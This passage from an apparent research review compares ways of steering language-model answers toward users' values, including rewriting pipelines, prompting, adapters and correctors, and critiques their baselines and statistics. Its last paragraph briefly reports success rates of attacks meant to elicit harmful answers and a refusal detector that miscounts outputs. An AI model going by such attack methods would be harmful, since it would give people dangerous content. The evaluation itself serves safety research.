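|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring; dependability | −3.3 / −3.7 | 6.5 / 6.7 |
| Conformity | Rules; interpersonal | 4.7 / −1.7 | 7.1 / 7.5 |
| Face | Power; security | 5.1 / 3.9 | 7.6 / 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity; benevolence | 2.5 / 4.0 | 6.7 / 5.9 |

Answers that were supposed to reject conformity still supported it, scoring +4.7, but the score fell to −1.7 when the prompt named conformity's two narrower forms. The models could therefore write answers that reject conformity, so the direct prompt was at least part of the problem. A rewriter that receives one number for conformity might have the same difficulty, and splitting the value in two, as Schwartz's later theory does, might help. But the indirect approach worked less well for humility.

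Steering was about as strong on questions barely related to the value as on relevant ones. This is only partly an advantage for a rewriter, because making an answer about file formats express benevolence requires adding material that the original doesn't contain.

In 100-turn conversations with Gemma-3 and Qwen3, the effect of a prompt also faded gradually toward neutral when the target for benevolence appeared only in the first turn. A pipeline avoids this by applying the shift to every answer, but repeating the target in the prompt would avoid it too.

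### Do value shifts add up?

VISA adds each value's shift to the original score independently of the other nine values. The rewriter may not be able to produce the resulting combination.

When Kim and colleagues steered two similar values together, the effects roughly added up. Asking for one strongly and the other slightly gave a corresponding mix, and swapping the strengths changed the mix as expected. Opposed values interfered with each other. When the researchers prompted a model to strongly reject both values in an opposed pair, such as conformity and hedonism, often one fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly.

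Kim and colleagues targeted five values at once, assigning strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different arrangements. The result depended mostly on which value got the +2. Negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, for example, benevolence ended up closer to neutral than to rejection. When universalism had the +2, conformity could fall even if its own target was positive.

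A translator can therefore identify every value correctly and still set a target the rewriter won't reach. If a user asks for advice that is much more ambitious, slightly more caring and less cautious, the translator might call for a large increase in achievement, a small increase in benevolence and a decrease in security. If the rewriter behaves like these models, achievement will rise, security will fall less than the user wanted, and benevolence may not rise at all.

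If such effects were predictable, the translator could allow for them. Suppose, for example, that each +1 requested for achievement raises it by 0.8 and lowers benevolence by 0.4, while each +1 requested for benevolence raises it by 0.8 and doesn't affect achievement. If a user wanted +0.5 on achievement alone and the translator requested exactly that, the result would be +0.4 on achievement and −0.2 on benevolence. To get the intended result, the translator would have to request about +0.63 on achievement and +0.31 on benevolence.

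This correction works only if effects grow in proportion to the request and add up across values. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for similar values with positive targets, but not in general. A translator would need different corrections for increases and decreases, and for different combinations of values. An engineer could instead have the assessor score the first rewrite, then ask the rewriter to make up the remaining difference. That takes more computation, and errors in the scores could shift the second rewrite in the wrong direction.

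A trained rewriter may combine values better than these prompted models did, since training greatly reduced steering error in Chang and colleagues' experiments. But VISA's rewriter is more constrained, because it has to express every value through the advice it was given.

### Keeping the facts

A rewrite can reach its target and still get a fact wrong. Chang and colleagues checked for this only loosely. They asked a language model whether the source and the rewrite broadly covered the same topics or events, and a person reviewed its rejections and a small sample of its approvals. A rewrite with a missing or invented detail could easily pass. In one example, the source describes a high school acquaintance who later went to Toronto to study. The trained model added that she had completed high school, which is a reasonable guess but isn't in the source.

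Tadimeti, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, examined meaning more closely, though for neutral rewording rather than changes of values. They tested Phi Silica, a Microsoft model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 1,000 short texts from slide decks. The untrained model sometimes changed the meaning by replacing a single term, such as "obligations" with "debts" or "A.A." with "Al-Anon", a different organisation.

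They then trained the model on 93,000 rewrites by GPT-5-Chat, a larger model from OpenAI. On scales from 1 to 5, its score for avoiding invented content rose from 4.27 to 4.76, and its score for preserving meaning rose from 4.75 to 4.92. Both new scores were close to GPT-5-Chat's, which were 4.79 and 4.94. But GPT-5-Chat was also the judge, so the gains may partly reflect imitation of its style. The model also became more conservative, with its novelty score falling from 3.59 to 2.92.

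One of Tadimeti and colleagues' examples of improvement is doubtful. The trained model changed "Not Interchangeable" to "Incompatible", which they present as more expressive vocabulary. But two parts can work together without being interchangeable, so the new version could mislead readers.

Rewriting for values is probably riskier than neutral rewording, because the rewriter can't protect the facts just by changing less. VISA's rewriter is only slightly larger than Phi Silica, and one wrong word in a long answer may hardly affect the consistency score. In a more direct test, people would list the facts, conditions and warnings in each original, then check each one in value rewrites at several strengths and in a neutral paraphrase by the same rewriter. Any additional errors in the value rewrites would then come from steering rather than from rewording.

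## Experiments comparing pipelines with prompting and fine-tuning

Tests of individual parts of a pipeline don't show whether the whole pipeline works better than prompting or fine-tuning the answering model. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they compared VISA's rewriter with prompted models and with rewriters trained in other ways.

### VISA's rewriter against prompted models

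In the main comparison, every model had to rewrite a finished answer to fit a target vector while keeping the answer's meaning. VISA's rewriter, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, had completed both stages of its training. Chen and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-3-Pro, none of which had any extra training, and tried three prompts on each. The simple prompt instructs the model in a few lines to match the target and keep the meaning, without defining the values or the scale. The detailed prompt is the one VISA's rewriter uses. The reasoning prompt adds an instruction to think before writing.

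| Rewriter | Prompt | Consistency (higher is better) | Distance from target (lower is better) | Cosine with target (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISA (Qwen3-4B) | Detailed | 0.873 | 0.776 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Not stated | 0.234 | 0.908 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o | Simple | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.709 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Simple | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
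| GPT-4o-mini | Detailed | 0.765 | 0.803 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o | Detailed | 0.679 | 0.772 | 0.721 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Detailed | 0.493 | 0.725 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning | 0.681 | 0.808 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 0.651 | 0.757 | 0.746 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Reasoning | 0.583 | 0.723 | 0.745 |

VISA has the best consistency, but Gemini-3-Pro gets closer to the target values than VISA does with every prompt. GPT-4o is also slightly closer with every prompt, but its lead with the simple prompt is only 0.004. The distances for single rewrites have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so if the errors were independent, telling this gap from chance would take about 46,000 test examples, more than the VCR-45K dataset contains. VISA and GPT-4o with the simple prompt are therefore tied on values. Gemini's lead is much larger and would show up reliably in about 150 examples.

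The model matches GPT-4o on values and beats it on consistency, which is an achievement for a model small enough to run cheaply. But part of its lead in consistency may be an artefact if the same entailment model supplied the training reward and scored the test.

More elaborate prompts didn't help much. Switching GPT-4o from the simple prompt to the detailed one lowered its consistency from 0.783 to 0.679 and didn't change its distance from the target. Under the detailed prompt, the rewriter has to supply new reasons for the same advice. These don't follow from the original text, which may be why the entailment score fell. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4o got a little closer to the target but lost more consistency.

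Chen and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the request for help in prioritising tasks. VISA's rewrite had a consistency of 0.87, while GPT-4o's, which added mentions of collective well-being and sustainable practices, scored 0.03. That score is very unusual for GPT-4o, which averaged at least 0.65 with every prompt.

The baselines in this comparison are all rewriters that receive a finished answer and a target vector, so the results show how well a small trained model performs the last step of the pipeline. The comparison did not include ordinary prompting, in which the model is given the user's values before it answers.

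### What a copy of the original would score

Chen and colleagues report no baseline that returns the original answer unchanged. Such a baseline needs no model and would have nearly perfect consistency, so a rewriter is useful only if it improves the value scores.

VISA's reward is the cosine plus the consistency plus 1. Using the averages in the table, that sum is 2.58 for VISA and 2.53 for GPT-4o-mini with the simple prompt. A copy of the original text, with a consistency of 1, would match VISA's total if the originals and their targets had an average cosine of 0.58. This is quite possible because the two vectors tend to point in similar directions, but Chen and colleagues don't report that average.

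Copying would do worse on distance. Their description of the dataset suggests that roughly 45% of the value scores differ by half a point between the two answers in a pair. If the rest were identical, a typical original would be

√(10 × 0.45 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.06

away from its target. VISA's average of 0.776 is well below that, so the rewriter probably does move answers toward their targets. The estimate is rough, though, and running the copy baseline on the test set would cost almost nothing.

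### Other ways of training the rewriter

Another experiment compared VISA's reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model during training. All four methods train the rewriter and leave the answering model unchanged, so the experiment can't show how a pipeline compares with fine-tuning the answering model.

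Chen and colleagues count a rewrite as a joint success if its distance from the target is below 0.8 and its consistency is above 0.3. These are the success rates:

| Rewriter | Untrained | SFT | DPO | SimPO | VISA's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.1% | 13.7% | 15.3% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 12.3% | 29.8% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
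| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 8.2% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 65.0% |

The consistency requirement is lenient. GPT-4o averaged 0.783 with a simple prompt, so a rewrite that scores 0.3 has probably lost or added a lot of content, yet it still passes. How strict the distance requirement is depends on the size of the requested change. If both vectors use the five-point scale, a rewrite can be off by half a point on two values (a distance of 0.71) but not on three (0.87), and it can't be off by a full point on any. That is fairly strict when the requested change is large. But when the target differs from the original by half a point on one or two values, an exact copy of the original passes.

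A higher threshold for consistency would lower all the success rates, but it would probably widen reinforcement learning's lead. With Qwen3-4B, the average consistency was 0.76 after reinforcement learning and about 0.49 after DPO or SimPO. The lenient threshold therefore overstates how reliable the rewriters are, but it doesn't favour VISA's method over the others.

The choice of baselines favours VISA. DPO and SimPO barely changed the models, moving average consistency by less than 0.05 and average distance by about 0.01 at most. Chen and colleagues give detailed settings for SFT and reinforcement learning but none for DPO and SimPO, and they don't say which pairs of rewrites those two methods learned from. Only reinforcement learning used scores for consistency and value match. A fairer test would give all the methods the same information to learn from. The untrained rewriter would write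 several candidates for each input, VISA's reward would rank them, and DPO would train on the best and worst.

At 0.6 billion weights, reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate, which went from 16.1% to 16.3%, and left the average distance from the target at 1.08. That distance is close to the rough estimate for copying, and consistency rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so the small rewriter may have learned mainly to change less. SFT reduced the distance to 0.91, but with a consistency of only 0.28. The same happened with Llama-3.2-1B. Chen and colleagues say their method achieves the lowest distance, but this is true only of the two larger models.

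The figures for Qwen3-4B are also hard to reconcile with the main comparison:

| Qwen3-4B | Consistency, main comparison | Consistency, training comparison | Distance, main comparison | Distance, training comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.234 | 0.512 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.873 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.821 |

Both sets of consistency scores fit the same formula, so a change in the definition probably doesn't explain the gap. The two experiments may have used different test examples, prompts or training runs, but Chen and colleagues don't say. VISA's lead over prompting depends on which of its two results for the same model is more representative. If the lower figures are typical, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the simple prompt have better consistency scores than VISA, and every prompted model in the main comparison gets closer to the target values than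 VISA does.

### Value drift when the answering model learns something else

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned answering models to teach them subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. This also changed the models' values, an effect the researchers call "value drift".

The test has 60 questions, each with a fixed reference answer and one of four cultural scales: traditional or secular, survival or self-expression, collectivist or individualist, and traditional or progressive gender roles. The model answers each question 20 times, and GPT-4o decides whether each answer or the reference leans further toward one end of the scale, such as the secular end. If GPT-4o judges 12 of the 20 answers to be more secular than the reference, the model scores 0.6 on that question. If the score rose to 0.75 after training on mathematics, the model's answers would have become more secular, even though the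 training was not intended to have that effect.

The method has some weaknesses. It uses GPT-4o's judgements in place of people's, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they combine the four scales into one number. They also don't report how much the scores change when they test the same unaltered model twice. This random variation is probably small, because they sampled answers at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers similar, but without the figure it is hard to tell how much drift should cause concern.

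A pipeline avoids this kind of drift, but it can't teach the model mathematics. A developer who needs a model that is better at mathematics still has to train it, and a pipeline can then at most correct the drift in its answers.

### Using the rewriter to produce training data

VISA's rewriter can also help during the fine-tuning itself. Chen and colleagues used it to rewrite the training data, searching for values that would let a model learn mathematics with less drift. The search repeats these steps:

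1. Draw several value vectors at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. For each vector, have the rewriter produce a version of the training data that expresses those values.
3. Briefly train a temporary copy of the answering model on each version.
4. Score each copy by R = accuracy + (1 − drift), where accuracy is the share of correct answers on mathematics questions from a standard exam benchmark.
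5. Shift the distribution toward the vectors whose copies scored above average.

Here is how the results compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data:

| Model | Training | Value drift | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary | 0.1191 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Rewritten data | 0.0775 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0 | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 0.0769 | 57.7% |
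| Qwen3-8B | Rewritten data | 0.0437 | 57.6% |

Drift fell by 35% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, with almost no loss of accuracy. The result shows that a rewriter can supply useful training data, after which the model no longer needs the rewriter to answer questions. Because this training changes the models' weights, the result is not evidence for leaving the answering model unchanged.

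The comparison favors the search, because the score that guides it combines the same two quantities that Chen and colleagues report as results. The search can try many versions of the data and keep the ones that do well on those measures, while ordinary fine-tuning gets one attempt. A fairer baseline would run ordinary fine-tuning with several learning rates and stopping points, choose the best run by the same score, and test it and the search's best result on new questions.

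Rewriting might also reduce drift for reasons unrelated to values. Text rewritten by a language model is often closer to how such models already write, so training on it may change them less. Rewriting the data without changing the values it expresses would show how much of the benefit comes from rewriting alone.

There is a problem with the published equations too. They update the centre of the distribution, μ, by

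μ ← μ + α v̄,

where v̄ is the average of the successful vectors and α is a step size. Suppose the search has already found the right centre, so that v̄ = μ. With α = 0.1, the centre would still grow by 10% in every round. The usual rule, μ ← μ + α(v̄ − μ), would leave it where it is. The equation for the spread of the distribution likewise only ever adds to it, although Chen and colleagues describe a search that narrows over time. The program they ran presumably differs from the printed equations, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would have to guess how.

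### Choosing which values to steer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting with training the answering model. They also tested a component, absent from VISA, that decides which of a user's values matter for a particular question.

The user first fills in a 57-item questionnaire, which gives a score for each of 19 values. Subtracting the user's average leaves a profile *u*, in which a positive score marks a value that the user ranks above their own average. A language model then reads the question and gives each value a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

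s_v = u_v × r_v,

and steers toward the two values with the highest products. It also picks up to two relevant values with negative profile scores for the model to play down.

Take an invented user who is offered the street-vendor residency and has these scores:

| Value | Profile score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | +1.1 | 0.5 | +0.55 |
| Self-direction (action) | +0.8 | 1 | +0.80 |
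| Caring | −0.4 | 1 | −0.40 |

The system emphasises self-direction and achievement and plays down caring. Hedonism is this user's highest value but has no bearing on the question, so it drops out. (Taken literally, the formula has an odd consequence. If a user gives low priority to every relevant value, the products are all negative, and irrelevant values with a product of 0 come out on top. A working system would have to exclude them.)

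Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 very different profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and paired each with 132 dilemmas. They ran the 20,064 combinations through Llama-3.1-8B under seven kinds of steering, and ran each dilemma ten times through the unsteered model. GPT-4o-mini rated the values in the answers, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning supported the recommendation. The main measure is the rank correlation ρ between the user's priorities and those in the answer, which is 1 when the relevant values come in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

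| Steering | Match with the user's values (ρ) | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt with the selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
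| LoRA adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details about the user barely helped. Naming a few selected values worked better than giving the model the user's whole profile, and it harmed the model's reasoning less.

However, most of that improvement seems to come from naming the values to play down. In a test with half as many answers, removing that part of the prompt lowered ρ from 0.363 to 0.295, close to the ρ for the full profile. The full profile also marks low priorities, but the model has to infer which of them the dilemma involves. Contrasting the relevant values apparently helps a model more than listing only what the user likes. VISA's value shift can express this contrast with positive and negative numbers.

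Combining the selected-values prompt with LoRA adapters gave the best match but reduced the logical quality of the answers. The prompt alone raised ρ by 0.24 over no steering and lowered quality by 0.18. Adding the adapters raised ρ by a further 0.15 and lowered quality by a further 0.40. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o gives lower scores to self-interested advice even when the argument is sound, and human readers did rate these answers less harshly. The ranking of the methods by quality may therefore be more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

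The advantage of training also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the selected-values prompt alone reached 0.541, and adding the adapters raised this only to 0.593. The adapters alone reached 0.249, well below the 0.399 for a prompt with the full profile. For a model that follows instructions well, a good prompt may make most of the training unnecessary. Prompting also needs no access to the weights, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh could repeat the prompting comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The selected values again scored higher than the full profile, at 0.354 compared with 0.214.

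Activation steering alone performed worse than the selected-values prompt on both Llama and Qwen. Kim and colleagues also tried activation steering, adding directions for Schwartz's values to the internal states of Qwen3-32B at strengths from −10 to +10, but even the largest effects were modest. A small network they trained to feed values into the model without a written prompt was also weak.

The main test gave the adapters an advantage. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained them on about 137 pairs of answers per value, using dilemmas generated by the same procedure as the test dilemmas. The prompts used no such training, so the adapters might contribute less on questions from real users. The main measure also covers only the values relevant to each dilemma. If the adapter for achievement made every answer more concerned with power, the measure would not detect this in dilemmas where power wasn't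 relevant.

No method served all users equally well. For people who put the protection of nature first, the best method raised ρ from the unsteered model's 0.24 to 0.61. For people who put dominance first, ρ rose from −0.04 to 0.41, which was a slightly larger gain but still a worse match. A rewriting pipeline might leave a wider gap between the groups, because it starts from the unsteered answer and, in VISA's case, has to keep that answer's recommendation.

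These results support dividing the work between components, though not in the way VISA does. The selection step is a separate module that worked with three models without retraining, and the best results came from feeding its output to a model with altered weights. VISA's translator could use the same selection step to convert a user's profile into a value shift, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't test any method that rewrites a finished answer.

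### How far a one-line prompt goes

Even naming a value in a single sentence can have a large effect. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model without safety training continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt was "Generate a short response", and the other prompt asked for a short response that aligned with a named value. They tested each of Schwartz's ten values and used an automatic detector to check whether the value was present before and after.

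Their score adds the dialogues where the value appeared (G, for gained) or remained (R), and subtracts those that lost it (L) and half of those that never had it (N):

S = G + R − L − N/2.

They then rescale the result so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best. Naming the value raised the average score across the ten values from 0.57 to 0.83.

Self-direction improved the most. The detector found it in 37% of the texts with the baseline prompt and in 84% when the prompt named it. Conformity rose only from 41% to 51%, and it was also among the hardest values to change when Kim and colleagues prompted other models. This suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to one model or one way of measuring.

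The detector is rather unreliable, with an F1 score of 0.66 on its own test data. If its mistakes were the same under both prompts, the measured difference would understate the true effect. But a reply to a prompt that mentions "security" may well contain the word "security", and a detector that reacts to the word would exaggerate the effect. The measure also treats opposition to a value the same as its absence, and it does not cover the other nine values. Abbo and Belpaeme therefore show that a plain prompt can make a value appear, but not whether it can bring that value to a chosen strength without side effects.

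How the prompt conveys the values also matters. *Teaching Values to Machines* compared prompts containing a short description of a person's dominant value with prompts containing a completed 40-item values questionnaire. The links between values and behaviour in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those in people when the models were given the description, and 0.415 when they were given the questionnaire. As with full profiles, giving the model more material to interpret worked less well than stating directly what to emphasise.

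### Value profiles against a different modular system

Kim and colleagues compared prompting with Modular Pluralism, a system by Feng and colleagues in which a large language model works with several smaller ones, each trained separately to represent a community. Modular Pluralism is modular in a different sense from VISA, since it has no component that scores an answer or rewrites it toward a target vector.

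The task was to predict how American demographic groups answered the multiple-choice questions in OpinionQA, a collection of opinion surveys. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the group's most common answer. The default prompt named only the group, while the profile prompt described the group's values. Kim and colleagues estimated these values from 5% of the survey data by measuring how strongly each answer option expressed each value and weighting the options by how many people chose them.

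| Model | Default prompt | Modular Pluralism | Profile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

The profile prompt did best with all three models, but its advantage over the default prompt was modest and uneven. Phi-4's accuracy for religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, while its accuracy for regional groups fell from 60.3% to 57.2%. The profile prompt also drew on the groups' own answers to part of the survey, information the default prompt lacked. Putting some of those answers directly into the default prompt would show whether translating them into values improves accuracy.

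Modular Pluralism did 8 to 17 points worse than simply naming the group, possibly because the small models' contributions led the large model to change answers it would have got right alone. If so, the same problem could affect any pipeline in which a weak component can overrule a strong one. The result isn't enough to judge rewriting pipelines, because predicting a survey answer is a different task from expressing a value in advice.

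### What each study held equal

A fair comparison would use the same model, computing budget, training data and evaluator for every method. None of these studies kept all four the same across a pipeline, prompting and fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Model size | Model calls per answer | Training data | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, VISA's rewriter and prompted models | Different: four billion weights against commercial models | One rewrite each, longer with the reasoning prompt | Only VISA's rewriter had task training | Same for all, but unnamed |
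| Chen and colleagues, ways of training the rewriter | Same within each comparison | Same | Only reinforcement learning used the reward scores | Same for all |
| Chen and colleagues, search for training data | Same | Same in use, but the search trains many temporary models | Original against rewritten data | GPT-4o for drift, exam questions for mathematics |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Same | One more for methods that select values | Only adapters and activation steering used answer pairs | GPT-4o-mini for values, GPT-4o for logic |
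| Abbo and Belpaeme | Same | Same | None | Same value detector |
| Kim and colleagues, survey predictions | Same main model, plus small ones for Modular Pluralism | More for Modular Pluralism | 5% of the survey for profiles, separate training for the small models | Actual survey answers |

None of these papers compares a complete rewriting pipeline with direct steering of the same answering model. Such a comparison would use one model and one set of questions from users whose values are known. The model would answer without steering, with the selected values in its prompt, and with adapters trained for those values. The pipeline would rewrite the unsteered answers, and the answering model would separately rewrite them when prompted with the same target values. The model's own rewrites are important because a large model may edit its own answers better than a small rewriter, however well trained.

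The methods would also need equal budgets of model calls. VISA makes three extra calls per answer, one for each part, so a prompted model should be allowed to write several answers and keep the one that an assessor prefers. Repeated attempts worked well for Chang and colleagues, so this might change the outcome. People or an independent assessor should give the final scores. The experiment should report results for factual questions and dilemmas separately, because a rewriter that must keep the recommendation has an advantage on factual questions and a disadvantage on dilemmas.

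## Experiments in reusing parts with other models and tasks

Separate parts could also save work, because an engineer could reuse a good assessor or rewriter elsewhere. "Reusable" can mean three things. A part may run alone, as when an assessor scores a collection of texts that no one plans to rewrite. It may keep working when a different base model writes the answers. Or it may keep working with different neighbouring parts, or for values it wasn't trained on. A rewriter might handle answers from any base model but still fail when a new assessor scores them on a slightly different scale.

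### Parts that run alone

Chen, Yang and colleagues say that VISA's components can be used independently, and Kim and colleagues say the same of VALUEFLOW's. For VISA, the evidence covers only the rewriter, which ran without the translator in the comparison with prompted models and when it rewrote mathematics training data.

The evidence that VALUEFLOW's evaluator can be reused is stronger. It scored answers from ten models and measured the values expressed by survey options. But Kim and colleagues compared its scores with people's judgements mostly on short statements. An evaluator always returns a number, so running it on new material shows little about whether its scores are accurate until someone checks them.

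### Training a corrector once for many models

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one small rewriter and attached it to many base models. They aimed to make answers more helpful, harmless and honest, not to express chosen values. The rewriter reads the question and the original answer, then writes a corrected answer, with no separate assessor or translator.

To get training data, Ji and colleagues had eight open models answer about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers and left acceptable ones alone. Let *x* be the question, *y*_o the original answer, *y*_c the corrected one, and μ_φ the corrector with weights φ. Training minimises

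−E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)],

which makes the corrected answers in the data more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. Ji and colleagues also found that a warm-up helped, in which the corrector first learned to copy answers unchanged.

The base model doesn't appear in the formula, so an engineer can attach Aligner to a model without access to its weights. Ji and colleagues justify the formula by considering the whole system. If π is the base model and π′ is the base model plus the corrector, then

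π′(y_c | x) ≥ μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) π(y_o | x),

because writing *y*_o and then correcting it is one of many ways to arrive at *y*_c. Training the corrector therefore raises a lower bound on the probability that the whole system writes the corrected answer. The bound is extremely loose, though. If the base model chose each of 100 word pieces with probability one half, π(y_o | x) would be below 10⁻³⁰. The mathematics allows Aligner to work with any model, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

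Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights and attached each to the same 11 base models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared answers before and after correction. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 50 better answers and 30 worse ones out of 100 give +20. The 7-billion-weight version averaged +21.9 for helpfulness and +23.8 for harmlessness on two sets of questions designed to test safety. (The abstract gives 68.9 for helpfulness, which matches the average of two other tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning about dialogues.)

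Most of the 11 base models had contributed to the training data. Six had written original answers, and two others had written corrections. Grouping the results for the 7-billion-weight corrector by role gives these averages:

| Role in the training data | Base models | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote original answers | Alpaca-7B, three Vicuna models, Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama2-13B-Chat | +22.6 | +29.7 |
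| Wrote corrections | GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat | +8.4 | +15.1 |
| No listed role | GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B | +29.4 | +17.8 |

The gains in the last row are good evidence that a corrector can work with a new base model. But Claude 2 accounts for most of the gain in helpfulness, and without it the average is +12.1. Correction more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, and judges may find longer answers more helpful. Length can't explain all of the improvement, since the smallest Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3% on a leaderboard that adjusts for length.

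Aligner also made some answers worse. On one of the two question sets, the 7-billion-parameter version lowered helpfulness by 6.6 points for Llama2-70B-Chat and by 5.7 points for Llama2-7B-Chat, even though Aligner was trained partly on that model's answers. All three sizes of Aligner slightly lowered GPT-4's truthfulness score, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. A developer would therefore need to test the corrector on each new base model, even if its average results are good.

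Aligner also compares correcting a model's answers with fine-tuning the model itself, a comparison missing for VISA. Corrected answers from Alpaca-7B beat those from a version trained with supervised fine-tuning by 23.1 points on helpfulness, and those from a version trained with DPO by 49.1. On harmlessness, the leads were only 0.4 and 0.1. The corrected system ran a second model for every answer, so the two approaches didn't use equal amounts of computation.

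A simpler alternative is to have the base model revise its own answer. When Ji and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to criticise and revise its answers, helpfulness rose more than it did with Aligner, a separate corrector (26.6 points compared with 17.5), but harmlessness rose less (15.3 compared with 26.9).

A corrector's output can also serve as training data, as VISA's rewritten texts did. Supervised fine-tuning on Aligner's corrections improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three models that Ji and colleagues tried. With DPO, however, Alpaca-7B gained 57.1 points in harmlessness but lost 51.3 in helpfulness.

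### Correcting while the model is still writing

Aligner can start only once the whole answer is written. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens this delay by correcting one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the base model continues from the corrected version. The training objective is the same as Aligner's, except that the corrector is also given the earlier sentences and predicts only the next one.

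Stream Aligner produces its first word after processing one sentence, and the wait is a tenth as long as with Aligner. It also takes 20% less time per token than Aligner, though it is still slower than using no corrector.

This arrangement relies more on the base model, so the corrector can be smaller. On mathematics problems, a corrector with 8 billion weights raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points, and one with 70 billion raised it by about 3.6 after 15 rounds. On the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, Stream Aligner added 5.8 points, while DPO added 0.3 and supervised fine-tuning subtracted 0.5.

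For ordinary questions, quality depended on the number of rounds. These are the scores, again wins minus losses, for Llama2-70B-Chat with a corrector of 2 billion weights:

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +70.9 | −32.7 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 5 | +62.7 | −13.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

The abstract gives the results for seven rounds. A developer would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, and with five the answers would have been less safe than the base model's own. Lou and colleagues attribute the later fall in helpfulness to wordiness. They report that Aligner scored only +21.3 and +7.2, but Ji and colleagues reported the same figures for a different set of questions from the one Lou and colleagues say they used. The comparison between the two correctors may be unfair as a result.

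Stream Aligner provides less evidence of transfer to new models than Aligner does, because all the base models in these tests had also supplied sentences for training. Its design could still be useful for value steering. If a corrector rewrote the opening of the residency advice to stress independence, the base model might go on to recommend leaving, which VISA's rewriter may not do. However, one bad correction could skew the rest of the answer. The developer also needs an interface that lets the base model continue a partly written text.

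The Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, works inside the base model. The value module has its own weights and leaves the base model's unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The module reads the base model's internal states at one layer, such as layer 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B.
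2. An encoder compresses them into a short vector *z*, and a discriminator scores how harmful *z* looks.
3. The slope of that score gives the change in *z* that would reduce it fastest.
4. A further network turns this change into several "bridge tokens". These are vectors that sit between the question and the answer, where the later layers process them like pieces of text.
5. After every five word pieces, the module computes new bridge tokens and blends them with the old ones:

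B_t = 0.8 B_{t−5} + 0.2 B_new.

The blending keeps the guidance from changing abruptly while letting it follow the answer as it develops.

Chen, Sun and colleagues tried the design on four models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. SVGT reduced the success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers from 67.0–77.2% to 14.0–19.4%, while DPO reduced it to 25.0–35.5%. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-3B, four judges agreed closely on the size of the reduction. The reported refusal rates are less reliable, because a program identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". For example, when asked for help destroying a historical artifact, GPT-2 with SVGT answered "I cannot recommend it enough", and the program counted this as a refusal.

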